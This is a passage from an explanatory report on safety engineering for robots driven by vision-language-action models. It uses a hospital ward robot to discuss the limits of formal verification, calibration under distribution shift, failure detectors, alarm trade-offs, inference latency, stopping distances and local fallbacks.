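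### Why nobody has proved a VLA safe

If filters depend so much on learned perception, engineers might prefer to verify the network itself. Existing verifiers take a network, a set of inputs and a property of the output, and try to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. Testing individual inputs can't prove this because the set is usually infinite.

One common method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a unit computes max(0, 2x − y), where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.2, its output must lie between 0.6 and 1.1. The verifier repeats this for every unit, layer by layer. The ranges always contain the true values, but they tend to be wider than necessary because the method ignores how x and y are related. After many layers, they can become too wide to prove anything.

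Exact methods avoid this by considering separately whether each unit outputs zero or not. With 300 such units, there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations. Good verifiers rule out most of them without checking each one, but the computation still grows quickly with the size of the network.

The classic success in verifying neural networks involved small ones. ACAS Xu, an experimental system that helps drones avoid other aircraft, uses networks with 300 hidden units and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. In 2017 a verifier called Reluplex proved several properties of these networks. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they typically prove something much narrower, such as that very slight changes to the pixels of one particular picture won't change its label. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has billions of parameters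 and often builds each chunk of actions in several passes, starting from random noise.

Even with faster verifiers, engineers would still have to define what to prove. For ACAS Xu, they can define a dangerous encounter with a few inequalities, because the inputs are already distances, angles and speeds. The ward robot's inputs are pixels, so proving that it never drives at a patient would require defining the set of all images that show a patient in its path, including patients under blankets, behind curtains or seen in a mirror. If engineers use a second network to define that set, the proof is only as reliable as that network. Proofs about tiny pixel changes don't help much, since a patient who moves 10 cm to the left changes thousands of pixels by large amounts.

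A proof about one output would also not cover a whole delivery, because each action changes what the cameras record next. To cover the delivery, the verifier would need a mathematical model of the ward, the people in it and how they appear on camera.

For now, engineers can prove properties of the parts of the robot that work with a few meaningful numbers. On the ward, a proof can cover the steps from the scanner's distance reading to the brakes. The hospital has only a measured error rate for the steps from the camera image to the conclusion that a cup contains water, and it needs to know whether that rate still applies outside the test ward.

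## Do uncertainty estimates stay reliable once the robot is deployed?

A hospital that has measured how often its robot mistakes disinfectant for water can rely on that error rate only while the bottles, labels and lighting stay similar. Conformal prediction has the same limitation because its guarantee assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Differences between the laboratory and the ward undermine this assumption, as does the effect of the robot's actions on what its cameras record next.

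### Why calibration wears off

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well failure detectors work when conditions change, using a two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. The researchers calibrated the detectors on successful runs in the usual setting. For the folding task, they then crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it. For the spill task, they gave the robot a green towel. Most detectors got worse with the old thresholds, and some flagged nearly every successful run. In simulation, the old thresholds still worked well after a camera moved by 10 cm, so it is hard to predict which changes will matter.

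The second effect occurs even if the ward never changes, because a single misjudged grasp can lead to situations that few calibration cases cover. KnowNo avoids this problem by treating a whole delivery as one case, so the calibration deliveries include the later effects of such mistakes. But this works only while the robot behaves as it did during calibration. A new model or safety filter changes how the robot moves, and therefore what it sees, so the hospital would have to calibrate again.

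### From one step to a whole delivery

A guarantee for each step becomes weaker over a whole task. If the chance of an error is at most ε at every step, the chance of at least one error in T steps is at most Tε, or at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T if the errors are independent. With independent errors and ε = 1%, the ward robot, which makes twenty movements per delivery, would make an error in up to 18% of deliveries, or about 91 of the day's 500. A VLA that outputs two action chunks a second makes 60 decisions in half a minute, so its chance of at least one error would be up to 45%.

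Under the simple bound, keeping the error rate for a whole delivery below 1% means limiting the rate for each movement to 0.05%. That requires at least 1,999 calibration cases instead of 99.

Many failure detectors avoid the problem by calibrating on whole runs. They compute a failure score throughout each successful run and use these scores to set a threshold that varies over time. With probability 1 − ε, the score of a new successful run stays below the threshold from start to finish. This limits false alarms but not missed failures.

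### Why a motion is harder to score than a choice

KnowNo's planner chooses among five lettered options, and a person can label the right one. A VLA instead outputs continuous motion, and there are countless good ways to reach for a cup. A conformal set of motions would be a region in a high-dimensional space, and a nurse would find it very hard to choose from that.

Many VLAs don't report a probability for their actions. Token-based models such as OpenVLA divide each dimension of an action into bins and assign a probability to each bin, much as a language model does with the next word. But diffusion and flow-matching models, such as π0.5, turn random noise into a motion over several passes. They can produce many sample motions, but they don't naturally give a probability for each one.

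If a policy gives a probability, it describes the next action, not the outcome of the task. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that a policy can remain confident about its next movement after a failure it can't undo. When a robot acts confidently on a wrong picture of the world, Or calls this a "silent failure" because the software keeps running and reports no fault.

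### Four signals of trouble

The cheapest signal is token confidence, since the model computes it anyway. It is available only for token-based models.

Disagreement is another signal. Engineers can run the policy several times on the same images and measure how much the motions differ, compare successive action chunks where they overlap in time, or compare separately trained models. Disagreement can be harmless, such as when half the samples pass a cup on the left and half on the right. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that differences between successive plans can become excessively large in fast-changing surroundings, which would include a busy ward. Sampling is also slow. In Xu and colleagues' tests, one detector that relied on sampling generated 256 samples and took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds for their own score.

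A detector can instead measure how far the current situation is from those in earlier runs. This works without examples of failure, but the score would rise for harmless changes, such as new curtains, as well as for dangerous ones, such as a patient on the floor.

The last signal comes from a probe, a small network that takes the VLA's internal features as input and estimates whether the run will fail. *SAFE* (2025) introduced such a probe, trained on labelled successes and failures from many tasks, and compared it with the other signals. The table gives results for π0-FAST, a token-based VLA. Each number is the chance, in percent, that the detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50. Each entry is for the variant that did best on new tasks.

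| Signal | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, familiar tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token confidence | 61 | 69 | 59 | 54 |
| Disagreement between samples | 80 | 81 | not tested | not tested |
| Disagreement between successive chunks | 83 | 85 | 45 | 38 |
| Distance from earlier runs | 92 | 85 | 80 | 60 |
| Probe on internal features | 93 | 84 | 87 | 64 |

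The most important result for the ward is the drop from 87 to 64 on the real arm, shown in the last row. A robot that follows almost any instruction will often be given new tasks, and its warnings are least reliable on those. The SAFE team suspects that failures on the real robot were too varied to share a recognisable pattern.

Simulated results can also overstate how well a failure detector works. In many benchmarks, a successful run ends early and a failed one continues until time runs out, so run length alone would identify every failure. SAFE corrected for this by scoring all runs of a simulated task at the same point in time.

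### How well calibrated current VLAs are

Zollo and Zemel measured the calibration of four token-based VLAs on simulated household tasks, with 500 runs per set of tasks. Their confidence score was the average probability of the tokens the model chose for its first action. To calculate the expected calibration error, they grouped the runs by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averaged the gaps.

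The calibration error ranged from 4.6 percentage points for MolmoAct on one set of tasks to 38.1 points for OpenVLA on a set of longer ones. OpenVLA succeeded in 53% of those longer runs, so if the whole error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 91%. A high success rate didn't ensure good calibration. UniVLA succeeded in 97% of runs on one set but had an error of 16 points. Nearly all of that error must be underconfidence, because confidence can't exceed 100%. On the ward, a robot this underconfident would ask for a lot of help it didn't need.

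OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through a task, as the robot gathered more information, and then stopped improving or got worse. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced calibration error by up to 40%. All the models tested had been fine-tuned for the tasks. Zollo and Zemel warn against taking the results as evidence that the policies are safe in the real world.

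A predictor can also have a low calibration error and be nearly useless. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared its method with a predictor that gave every run the same confidence, the average success rate. That predictor had a calibration error of only 1.7 points, compared with 6.2 for VLAConf, but it couldn't distinguish a failing run from a successful one. Given one of each, VLAConf assigned higher confidence to the successful run 88% of the time.

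VLAConf works with flow-matching models because it measures how familiar a situation is, without needing token probabilities. A small network learns to predict a random string of +1s and −1s assigned to each moment in the successful demonstrations. If similar moments occur n times, the best prediction for each entry in the string is the average of n random signs, whose expected square is 1/n. A large output therefore means that the robot is in a situation that was rare in the demonstrations. A formula with two parameters, fitted to labelled successes and failures, converts the size of the output into a probability of success.

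The results on a real arm are less convincing. Huang and colleagues report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Giving every attempt a confidence equal to the task's true success rate s would score s(1 − s).

| Real task | Successful runs | Brier score, VLAConf | Brier score, constant guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
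| Cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Duck into cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

In these 151 runs, VLAConf's confidence was no more accurate than using the robot's success rate on each task as the estimate. The comparison puts VLAConf at a slight disadvantage, because nobody knows the exact success rate in advance.

### What failure detectors catch

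SAFE raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold set on familiar tasks, which should keep the false alarm rate at or below a chosen limit. On new tasks, the rate exceeded that limit on three of five benchmarks. Still, the alarms often came before a person watching the recording would have stepped in. On one simulated benchmark, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, perhaps because it had learned which situations the policy handles badly.

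Xu and colleagues' detector, FAIL-Detect, is trained only on successful runs. Its best failure score comes from a network that maps observations from those runs to random noise centred on zero. The score is the squared distance from zero, which is large for unfamiliar observations. With the best detector in each test setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The alarm usually came before a successful run would have finished.

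On the ward, a detector with that accuracy would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose five of the day's 500 deliveries fail, and the detector catches 75% of failures and wrongly flags 25% of successes. It would raise about four correct alarms and 124 false ones that day, so a nurse who dismissed every alarm would be right about 97% of the time.

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks each action chunk before the robot carries it out. If its network rejects a chunk, the VLA generates another, up to a limit of five. On about 100,000 simulated chunks, the network caught 98% of the invalid ones and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. One in five of those chunks was invalid, compared with about one in twenty in the data as originally collected. At that lower rate, about half of all rejections would be mistakes. "Invalid" here means that another learned model rated the chunk poorly, so the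 98% does not measure how many accidents the check would prevent.

Pre-VLA raised the average success rate on four sets of simulated tasks from 30.8% to 37.6%. But if all five candidate actions fail the check, the system runs the one with the best estimated value instead of stopping. That may be sensible in a simulator, but a robot next to a patient should stop.

Newer detectors are meant to give more precise warnings. *FailureSpot* (2026) tries to identify when a failure begins, and *ReAP* (2026) predicts the risk of the action the policy is about to take.

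### When an alarm is worth acting on

Detecting a failure helps only if the robot can still do something about it. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the simulator's state throughout each run and tried alternatives from those points, 128,340 times in all. One VLA failed in 66 of 481 runs. Only 14 of those 66 runs had any point from which the robot had at least a 50% chance of succeeding by carrying on. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused and backed away, raised this to 34.

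They also calculated how many false alarms a detector can afford if the response is to stop and start again. Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures the detector catches, S the average cost saved by stopping a failed run early, and F the cost of interrupting a successful run. The detector saves p × d × S per run and costs (1 − p) × f × F, where f is its false-alarm rate. It breaks even at

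f = p/(1 − p) × dS/F.

In the tests, false alarms were tolerable in only 2.0–3.3% of successful runs, even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately. This limit falls as robots fail less often. If 1% of deliveries failed instead of 14%, with S and F unchanged, the limit would be about 0.2%, or one false alarm a day on the ward.

This calculation includes time and resets but not injuries. If some failures would hurt a patient, S is much larger. If it were a hundred times larger, the ward could accept about a hundred false alarms a day, as long as the staff still responded to them. The calculation is therefore a stronger argument against using one alarm for every kind of failure than against using alarms for dangerous ones.

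### Three repairs and what they assume

The simplest fix is to recalibrate on site. When Xu and colleagues set thresholds using successful runs from the changed setting, their detectors generally worked better. Huang and colleagues recalibrated VLAConf for each altered benchmark and got average calibration errors of 2 to 4 points, although a few confident failures remained under some changes of lighting and wording. Recalibration assumes that conditions on the ward will stay similar to those in which the hospital collected its calibration data. VLAConf also needs labelled failures, so the robot has to fail on the ward before the hospital can recalibrate VLAConf.

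**Adaptive conformal methods adjust the target while the robot works.** Xu and colleagues suggest this as a next step for failure detection. Let ε be the error rate the hospital wants, and ε_t the working target at decision t. Let e_t be 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. After each decision, the software updates the target:

ε_(t+1) = ε_t + η(ε − e_t),

where η is a small step size. A miss lowers the working target, so the next sets are larger and the robot asks more often. Adding up T updates gives

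(e_1 + … + e_T)/T − ε = (ε_1 − ε_(T+1))/(ηT).

The working target can't go far below 0, because the set then includes every option and can't miss, or far above 1, because the set is then empty and always misses. The average error rate over T decisions therefore differs from ε by at most (1 + η)/(ηT), however the ward changes. With η = 0.01 and 500 decisions a day, the difference is at most 20 percentage points after one day and 1 point after twenty days.

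The proof does not require exchangeability, but it assumes that the software receives the right answer after every decision. A nurse provides it when the robot asks, but when the robot acts alone, a mistake may go unnoticed. The method also makes the robot less cautious after a long run of correct answers, until it makes another mistake. That is acceptable if the robot might mix up juice and water, but a hospital would not want it when the robot handles disinfectant. Errors can also still cluster, for instance on night shifts.

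A third repair allows for a limited shift in advance. If the total variation distance between the calibration cases and the ward's cases is at most δ, then no event's probability differs between them by more than δ, so the sets miss the right answer at most ε + δ of the time. With a target of 10% and a shift of 5%, the limit becomes 15%, which may be tolerable. But with a target of 1 in 10,000, a shift of just 1% raises the limit from one wrong set every 20 days to about five a day. The hospital also has to know δ, and it can't measure in advance how far next month's patients will differ from last month's.

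Reweighting the calibration data can make the uncertainty estimates more reliable if the change in the mix of requests is known. For example, when medicines are three times as common on the ward as in the calibration data, each medicine case should count three times as much relative to the others. But reweighting can't make up for kinds of cases missing from the calibration data.

### Knowing what the robot doesn't know

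Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argues that nobody can prove a robot safe in an open world, because a proof would require perfect knowledge of what the system doesn't know, which he considers impossible. Traditional safety engineering starts from the failure rates of parts such as brakes. To extend it to perception, the system has to quantify its uncertainty accurately, so that the controller can be cautious when necessary. Dietterich considers this problem solved for ordinary noise in familiar situations. For unfamiliar ones, the system needs internal features that separate new things from known things, and he believes no one can guarantee that it has them.

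For example, if the ward robot's vision network represents disinfectant in a new bottle exactly as it represents water, all the signals described above that rely on that network fail at once.

The argument is convincing for hazards that a robot has to recognise. It is weaker for a certified scanner, which stops the robot for any object in its scanning plane, familiar or not, but the proof of safety still depends on assumptions about the floor and the brakes. Dietterich suggests describing safety as provable "modulo assumptions", stating those assumptions explicitly and measuring progress by how far engineers can reduce them.

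Supporters of measured risk can accept all this and still argue that a bound is useful if someone keeps checking it. Suppose staff inspect 20 randomly chosen deliveries a day, and a supplier's new label raises the rate of wrong items to 5%. The chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, on the first day and 95% within three days, during which the robot would make about 75 wrong deliveries. Monitoring limits how long a new problem lasts, which is enough if people can correct the mistakes. But if the robot delivers disinfectant by mistake, the first few deliveries could kill someone before staff find the error.

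Monitoring also has to continue when budgets are cut. Dietterich, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warns that the biggest threat to a deployed system is often losing the staff and money that keep it safe.

### When the robot asks too often

All of these repairs make a robot more cautious when it is unsure, which usually takes up someone's time. KnowNo's kitchen tests imply 335 questions a day, which would take a nurse nearly two hours to answer at 20 seconds each.

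Tired nurses could also give worse answers. If they answered 2% of the 335 questions wrongly, they would add about seven errors a day, while a robot whose sets missed the right answer in one delivery in a thousand would add only one every two days. Making the robot even more cautious could then increase the total number of errors, because it would ask more questions. Annoyed staff could also switch the protection off, the same risk that Auto GCAS's developers faced with pilots.

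There is little direct evidence on how people react to a foundation-model robot that asks for help too often. In the closest test, Huang and colleagues' system briefly handed control to another policy rather than a person, so the test couldn't measure fatigue or annoyance. Help in 10% of simulated runs raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%, while help in a random 9% raised it only to 89.7%. Help in 30% of runs produced a lower success rate than help in 10%, at 92.0%. The team chose which runs to help after seeing each one in full, so a robot that had to decide during a run would probably do worse.

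Hospitals can reduce the burden by matching the response to the possible harm. The robot could deliver juice without asking, even if it occasionally brings the wrong one, but always ask about an unlabelled liquid. Before it interrupts anyone, it could also look again from another angle or generate a new motion. A false alarm then takes up a second or so of the robot's time instead of a nurse's attention, provided the robot can wait safely where it is.

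## Can large models act within the time a hazard allows?

If the ward robot is unsure about a motion while standing at the trolley, it can take a second to generate another. When driving, it travels 1.2 m in that second, possibly towards a patient who has just stepped out from behind a curtain.

Engineers call a system real-time if it meets its deadline every time, so the longest delay matters, not the average. Suppose one computer always reacts in 0.4 seconds, while another usually takes 0.1 seconds but needs 2 seconds one time in a thousand. The second is almost four times as fast on average, but only the first is safe for a robot that has to react within half a second.

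### How far the robot travels before it stops

A robot that drives at speed v, reacts after a latency L and brakes at b needs a distance of

D = vL + v²/(2b) + m

to stop, where m is a safety margin. Suppose the hospital has fitted stronger brakes, which slow the ward robot by at least 1.6 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², and wants a margin of 0.2 m. With a latency of 0.25 seconds, the robot needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 m. With a latency of 1 second, it needs 1.85 m.

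This assumes the person stands still. The separation-distance rule in industrial robot standards also includes how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes, plus allowances for errors in measured positions. The ward robot takes 0.75 seconds to brake from 1.2 m/s. A patient who walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, a common assumption in machinery safety, covers 1.6 m during a 0.25-second latency and the braking, or 2.8 m if the latency is 1 second. Even without the allowances, the required distances grow to 2.55 m and 4.65 m, and a robot on a ward is rarely 4.65 m from everyone.

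### Where the time goes

*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open VLAs on two computers small enough to fit on a robot, one of them NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, and split each model call into stages. First, an ordinary processor prepares the camera images and copies them to the accelerator, the chip that runs the network. The VLA's visual encoder, language model and action decoder then run one after another.

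Generating the motion was the longest stage in 14 of the 19 configurations on the Jetson. The time it takes is roughly the number of passes through the action-generating part of the model multiplied by the time per pass. Token-based models need one pass per token, at 20–52 ms each. VLA-0 generates 208 tokens per call, which took 6.3 seconds. Flow-matching models refine a whole chunk of actions over a few passes, and some other models need only one pass.

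Model size matters much less. The number of parameters explained 9% of the variation in latency on the Jetson. VLA-0, with 3.8 billion parameters, took 53 times as long as GR00T N1.7, which has 3.1 billion.

Each pass must also read the model's weights from memory, which is slow on a robot. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) gives the Thor's memory bandwidth as 270 GB/s, compared with 8 TB/s for the B100, a data-centre chip. Running the model on a remote computer avoids this bottleneck but adds network delay. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, cite a delay of 13 ms for a wired connection in perfect conditions and expect more than 20 ms in realistic ones.

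A latency figure is hard to interpret without knowing the hardware and software used. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) measured 310 ms per call for π0.5 on the older Jetson Orin and 127 ms on the Thor. For the same model on the Thor, Xu and colleagues report 318 ms without optimisation and 44 ms with all optimisations applied. Theoretical estimates can also be optimistic. The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) estimated that the Orin could run π0.5 at most about five times a second, but the measured 310 ms per call allows only about three.

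A small model on a weak computer can be slower than a large one on a strong computer. *Do Inference Optimisations Survive the Closed Loop?* (2026) tested SmolVLA, which has about a ninth of π0.5's parameters, on a Jetson Orin Nano. A call took about 0.86 seconds, including 0.03 seconds to send the request and return the answer.

The next table shows the distance the ward robot would need to stop for a stationary patient if it relied on each model to detect the patient and brake.

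| Model and hardware | Latency per call | Stopping distance at 1.2 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, optimised, Jetson AGX Thor | 0.044 s | 0.70 m |
| π0.5, Jetson Orin | 0.31 s | 1.02 m |
| SmolVLA, Jetson Orin Nano | 0.86 s | 1.68 m |
| VLA-0, Jetson AGX Thor | 6.3 s | 8.2 m |
| GPT-6 Astra, remote | 18.3 s | 22.6 m |

These distances are too short for a safety calculation because they are based on typical latencies, not the longest ones. They also assume that the patient already appears in the image that the call starts with.

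### General-purpose models take seconds or minutes

*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 92.1% of 800 simulated runs in which it had to remember things such as where an object was. Astra needed 7,563 calls, which took an average of 18.3 seconds each. The simulator paused during every call, so nothing in the scene moved while the model computed its response.

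Astra's trial with a walking four-legged robot also took place in a paused simulation. The robot needed 50 commands a second, which left 20 ms for each one. According to 虎嗅网, the simulator therefore waited for every answer, and 250 calls produced about five seconds of walking. A real robot can't be paused between commands, so it would have fallen long before the second one arrived.

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* reports another test, in which a 30-second run of movement used 250 model calls. The calls averaged 39.86 seconds each, for a total wait of nearly 2.8 hours.

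Large models are also slow to complete whole tasks. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) measured 28.4 minutes per attempt on RoboDojo, more than ten times as long as a family of specialised policies, though the settings differed. On real robots, some tasks took about 20 minutes because Astra kept correcting and repeating its movements.

General-purpose models will probably finish tasks much sooner, but this may not help with hazards. Playground puts the best model's time at about 30 minutes per completed task on the hardest real-robot tasks it tracks, and projects 3 minutes within a year if progress since September continues. The projected gain comes entirely from failing less often, so a model could achieve it without reacting any faster to a person who steps in the way.

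If the ward robot relied on Astra to detect people and had 1.5 m of clear floor ahead, the stopping-distance formula would limit it to about 7 cm/s. A 60 m round trip would then take 14 minutes.

### Action chunks hide new hazards

Ten of the 19 configurations in VLA-HWBench generated actions on the Jetson as fast as the simulated robot used them, one every 50 ms. π0.5 did so easily, even without optimisation, because each call produces a chunk of 50 actions that lasts 2.5 seconds. But the benchmark's robot carries out the whole chunk before the model receives another image. If the ward robot drove this way, it could travel 3 m using an image taken before the patient appeared.

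So a model can keep up with the robot and still react too late. Let s be the number of actions the robot carries out between images, Δt the duration of each action and δ the time for one call. A hazard that appears just after an image has to wait for the next one and then for the model's answer, so the longest reaction time is

sΔt + δ.

Executing 25 actions of 20 ms each takes 0.5 seconds, and a call of 0.1 seconds brings the total to 0.6 seconds, six times the latency of the call alone. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that its definition of inference delay excludes the time the camera takes to deliver the image, which adds to the total.

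Developers could make the robot replan after every few actions, but the motion may then become jerky. If one chunk of actions takes the arm over an obstacle and the next takes it underneath, switching between them halfway could produce a violent movement that the training data never contained. Pausing until the next chunk is ready avoids this jump, but it slows the robot and creates movements that differ from the demonstrations.

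### Real-time chunking

Real-time chunking, introduced by Black and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence, lets a robot keep moving smoothly while its model computes. It works with flow-matching and diffusion models without retraining them.

1. While the robot carries out one chunk, the software takes a new image and starts to compute the next.
2. It estimates the delay d, measured in actions, as the longest delay in its recent record. The robot will carry out d more actions from the old chunk before the new one is ready, so the software fixes the first d actions of the new chunk to match them.
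3. The model fills in the rest, much as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture. The software pulls the next actions towards the old plan with a weight that falls from 1 to 0, and leaves the last actions free.
4. As soon as the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to it.

The team tested this with π0.5 on a two-armed robot, using 28 hours of robot time on six tasks that included lighting a candle with a match and making a bed. The method raised the time per call from 76 to 97 ms, but the robot got more done than with any alternative. It did equally well when the researchers added 100 or 200 ms of delay, while a robot that paused between chunks got steadily slower. Averaging overlapping chunks made the arms oscillate so badly with the added delays that it triggered the protective stop.

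These results measure speed and success, and none of the tasks tested how the robot reacts to a sudden hazard. With 200 ms of added delay, about 16 actions, or 0.32 seconds of motion, are already fixed whenever the software takes an image. Even if the software takes images as often as possible, it may not capture a hazard that appears just after one image until 0.32 seconds later, and the robot may take another 0.32 seconds to respond. In those 0.64 seconds, the ward robot would travel 0.77 m at 1.2 m/s. Smooth motion could make the danger harder for people to notice, because the robot no longer pauses when its information is old.

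A later version moves the extra computation into training. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, trained a model to continue from actions that were already fixed, with random delays of up to 200 ms. On a remote H100, a data-centre chip, average latency, including the network, fell from 135 to 108 ms. The robot built boxes and made espresso about as well and as fast as with the original method. But developers have to choose the range of delays before training, so a slower network than they expected would expose the model to delays it wasn't trained on.

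*PACT-VLA* (2026) generates several candidate chunks, then checks them against images that arrived while the model was computing, before the robot commits to one. This is closer to what a ward needs, but the robot can avoid a patient only if at least one candidate happens to do so.

### A slow model paired with a fast one

Another remedy is to divide the work between a large model that plans and a small one that moves the robot. The training-time chunking paper names Gemini Robotics and GR00T as examples. The robot company Figure reported in February 2025 that in its own version, Helix, a model with 7 billion parameters processes the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second, and a network with 80 million parameters controls the upper body 200 times a second.

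The small network can correct a slipping grip within milliseconds. It can't respond as quickly to a hazard that only the large model recognises, because it has to wait for that model's next output. In Helix the wait is about an eighth of a second plus computing time, which is short enough for many hazards. If Astra were the large model, the small network would be acting on an assessment at least 18 seconds old.

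Pairing can also reduce what the large model contributes. A system that used Astra only as a planner completed 79.1% of the memory tasks, compared with 92.1% for a system in which Astra chose the gripper positions itself. Other differences between the systems may explain part of that gap.

### Compression and on-board computing

Developers can also make the model itself faster. Xu and colleagues did this for π0.5 on the Jetson Thor in three steps. Compiling the program made it 2.5 times as fast, replacing the standard software with specialised code made it another 1.8 times as fast, and storing the weights in fewer bits added a further factor of 1.6. Together, these steps cut the time per call from 318 to 44 ms. For GR00T N1.7, the time fell from 119 to 46 ms.

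Williams reports that in 2023 the largest version of RT-2 needed four AI chips outside the robot and output only one to three commands a second. A model like π0.5 can now run more than 20 times a second on board the robot, so it doesn't depend on a network that might fail.

But compression changes what the robot does. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The actions had a similarity to the originals of at least 0.998 with 8-bit weights and at least 0.93 with 4-bit weights. For two directions in space, 0.93 would be a difference of about 22 degrees. Even compiling π0.5 changed its actions and could flip a command to open or close the gripper, which on the ward might mean dropping a cup of tea. A hospital would therefore have to test and calibrate the compressed model rather than rely on results for the original.

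The fastest software also exists for only two of the 18 models, and optimizing one part of a model doesn't always make the whole model faster. When researchers stored SmolVLA's language weights in 8 bits on the Orin Nano, the time per call rose from 825 to 882 ms. Compiling another component reduced it to 854 ms, which was still slower than the original.

### Why the longest delay is hard to bound

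For a simple braking program on a simple processor, engineers can follow every path through the code and calculate the longest time it could take to run. An accelerator makes this much harder because it may share memory with other programs, slow down when hot and schedule its work in ways the manufacturer doesn't fully publish. On the Jetson, even image preparation ran irregularly. Waking idle parts of the processor took a third of GR00T N1.7's preparation time.

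Some models also take longer in some scenes than in others. Four of the 19 configurations in VLA-HWBench generate a varying number of tokens, and their latency varied by 12–122% over 24 images from a single run. A model that reasons before it acts may generate the most text in a crowded or unfamiliar scene, when the robot needs to respond quickly.

Delays are worse when the robot calls a model in a data centre. The request can wait behind other customers' requests, and a hospital's wireless network can drop out when the robot passes a lift. No test can rule out a longer delay than any seen so far. If 99.9% of answers arrive on time and the robot needs two a second, one will be late about every eight minutes on average.

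Real-time chunking depends on the same kind of guess, since it uses the longest recent delay as its estimate of the next one. If a chunk holds 50 actions of 20 ms each and the software requests the next chunk after 25 actions, the robot has half a second of motion left at the time of the request. If the network drops out for longer than that, the robot runs out of actions.

### What a local fallback must do

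A timer on the robot can enforce the deadline, even though the model isn't guaranteed to meet it. If no valid command arrives in time, the timer starts a fallback, such as a controlled stop. The fallback has to run without the network or the hardware accelerator, and engineers must be able to calculate its longest reaction time. The robot also has to drive slowly enough that there is always enough space to complete the fallback.

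Stopping the wheels is simple, but the arm may be holding hot tea over a patient. The arm's fallback should be to slow down without tilting the cup and then hold it level. Its controller must keep running after the stop, so the stop must not cut the controller's power.

A timer detects only late commands, so a command to drive into someone would pass if it arrived on time. The scanner must therefore be able to trigger the fallback directly. If the scanner and brakes react within 0.1 seconds, the ward robot needs 0.77 m to stop for a stationary person, however slow the model is. This is the best argument for leaving collision avoidance to an independent safety layer. A large model's latency therefore matters most for hazards the scanner can't detect.

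Williams reports that robots run by models like Astra would probably still need a small local model in case the connection fails. That model could finish a delivery or drive the robot out of a doorway. The local model would not replace the fallback, because it is also a neural network running on an accelerator and has the same timing problem.

### Safety checkers that answer too late

A model that checks another model's actions has to meet the same deadline. Suppose a patient reaches towards a bottle of disinfectant on the moving robot. A reasoning model might recognise the danger, but if it takes ten seconds to do so, the patient will already have picked up the bottle.

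Checks that need less computation also take time. On the Jetson Thor, π0.5 took 127 ms to generate one action chunk and 267 ms to generate 20 at once, which would show how much the policy's samples disagree. That delay may be acceptable before a grasp, but not if the check is the only way to detect someone in front of the wheels.

FORTRESS, a system from researchers at Stanford and NVIDIA, does the slow reasoning in advance. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested it on a drone that had to find a safe roof to land on when its route became dangerous. During normal flight, a vision-language model picks out possible landing places and a reasoning model lists kinds of danger, such as high temperature or people nearby. The software stores both.

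It then prepares a fast test for danger. A text-embedding model turns each description of a place into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. The software measures how close each known safe description is to each kind of danger and uses conformal prediction to set a threshold. A new place counts as unsafe if its description is closer to a danger than the threshold allows. For example, the system can accept a ladder but reject a person on a ladder, without having encountered an accident.

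| When | Step | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In advance | Find fallback locations | 5.8 s |
| In advance | List dangers | 3.7–15.7 s, depending on the model |
| In advance | Set thresholds | 3.9–5.4 s |
| After an alarm | Check a place for danger | 0.011 s |
| After an alarm | Plan a path to safety | 1.28 s |

The danger check is easily fast enough for the ward, but the whole response takes about 1.3 seconds. If the ward robot waited for the plan before braking, it would need 2.2 m to stop. The planner's time also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.55 seconds, and the average and standard deviation don't give an upper bound on that time. The drone used a Jetson Nano, a small computer, so newer hardware would probably be faster. A wheeled robot should still brake first, then use the plan to decide where to go.

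The quick check was also fairly accurate. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best embedding model had a balanced accuracy of 90%, compared with 87% for the best reasoning model asked on the spot. On two sets of invented descriptions, the best embedding scores were 97% for boats and 90% for cars, compared with 83% and 86% for the reasoning models.

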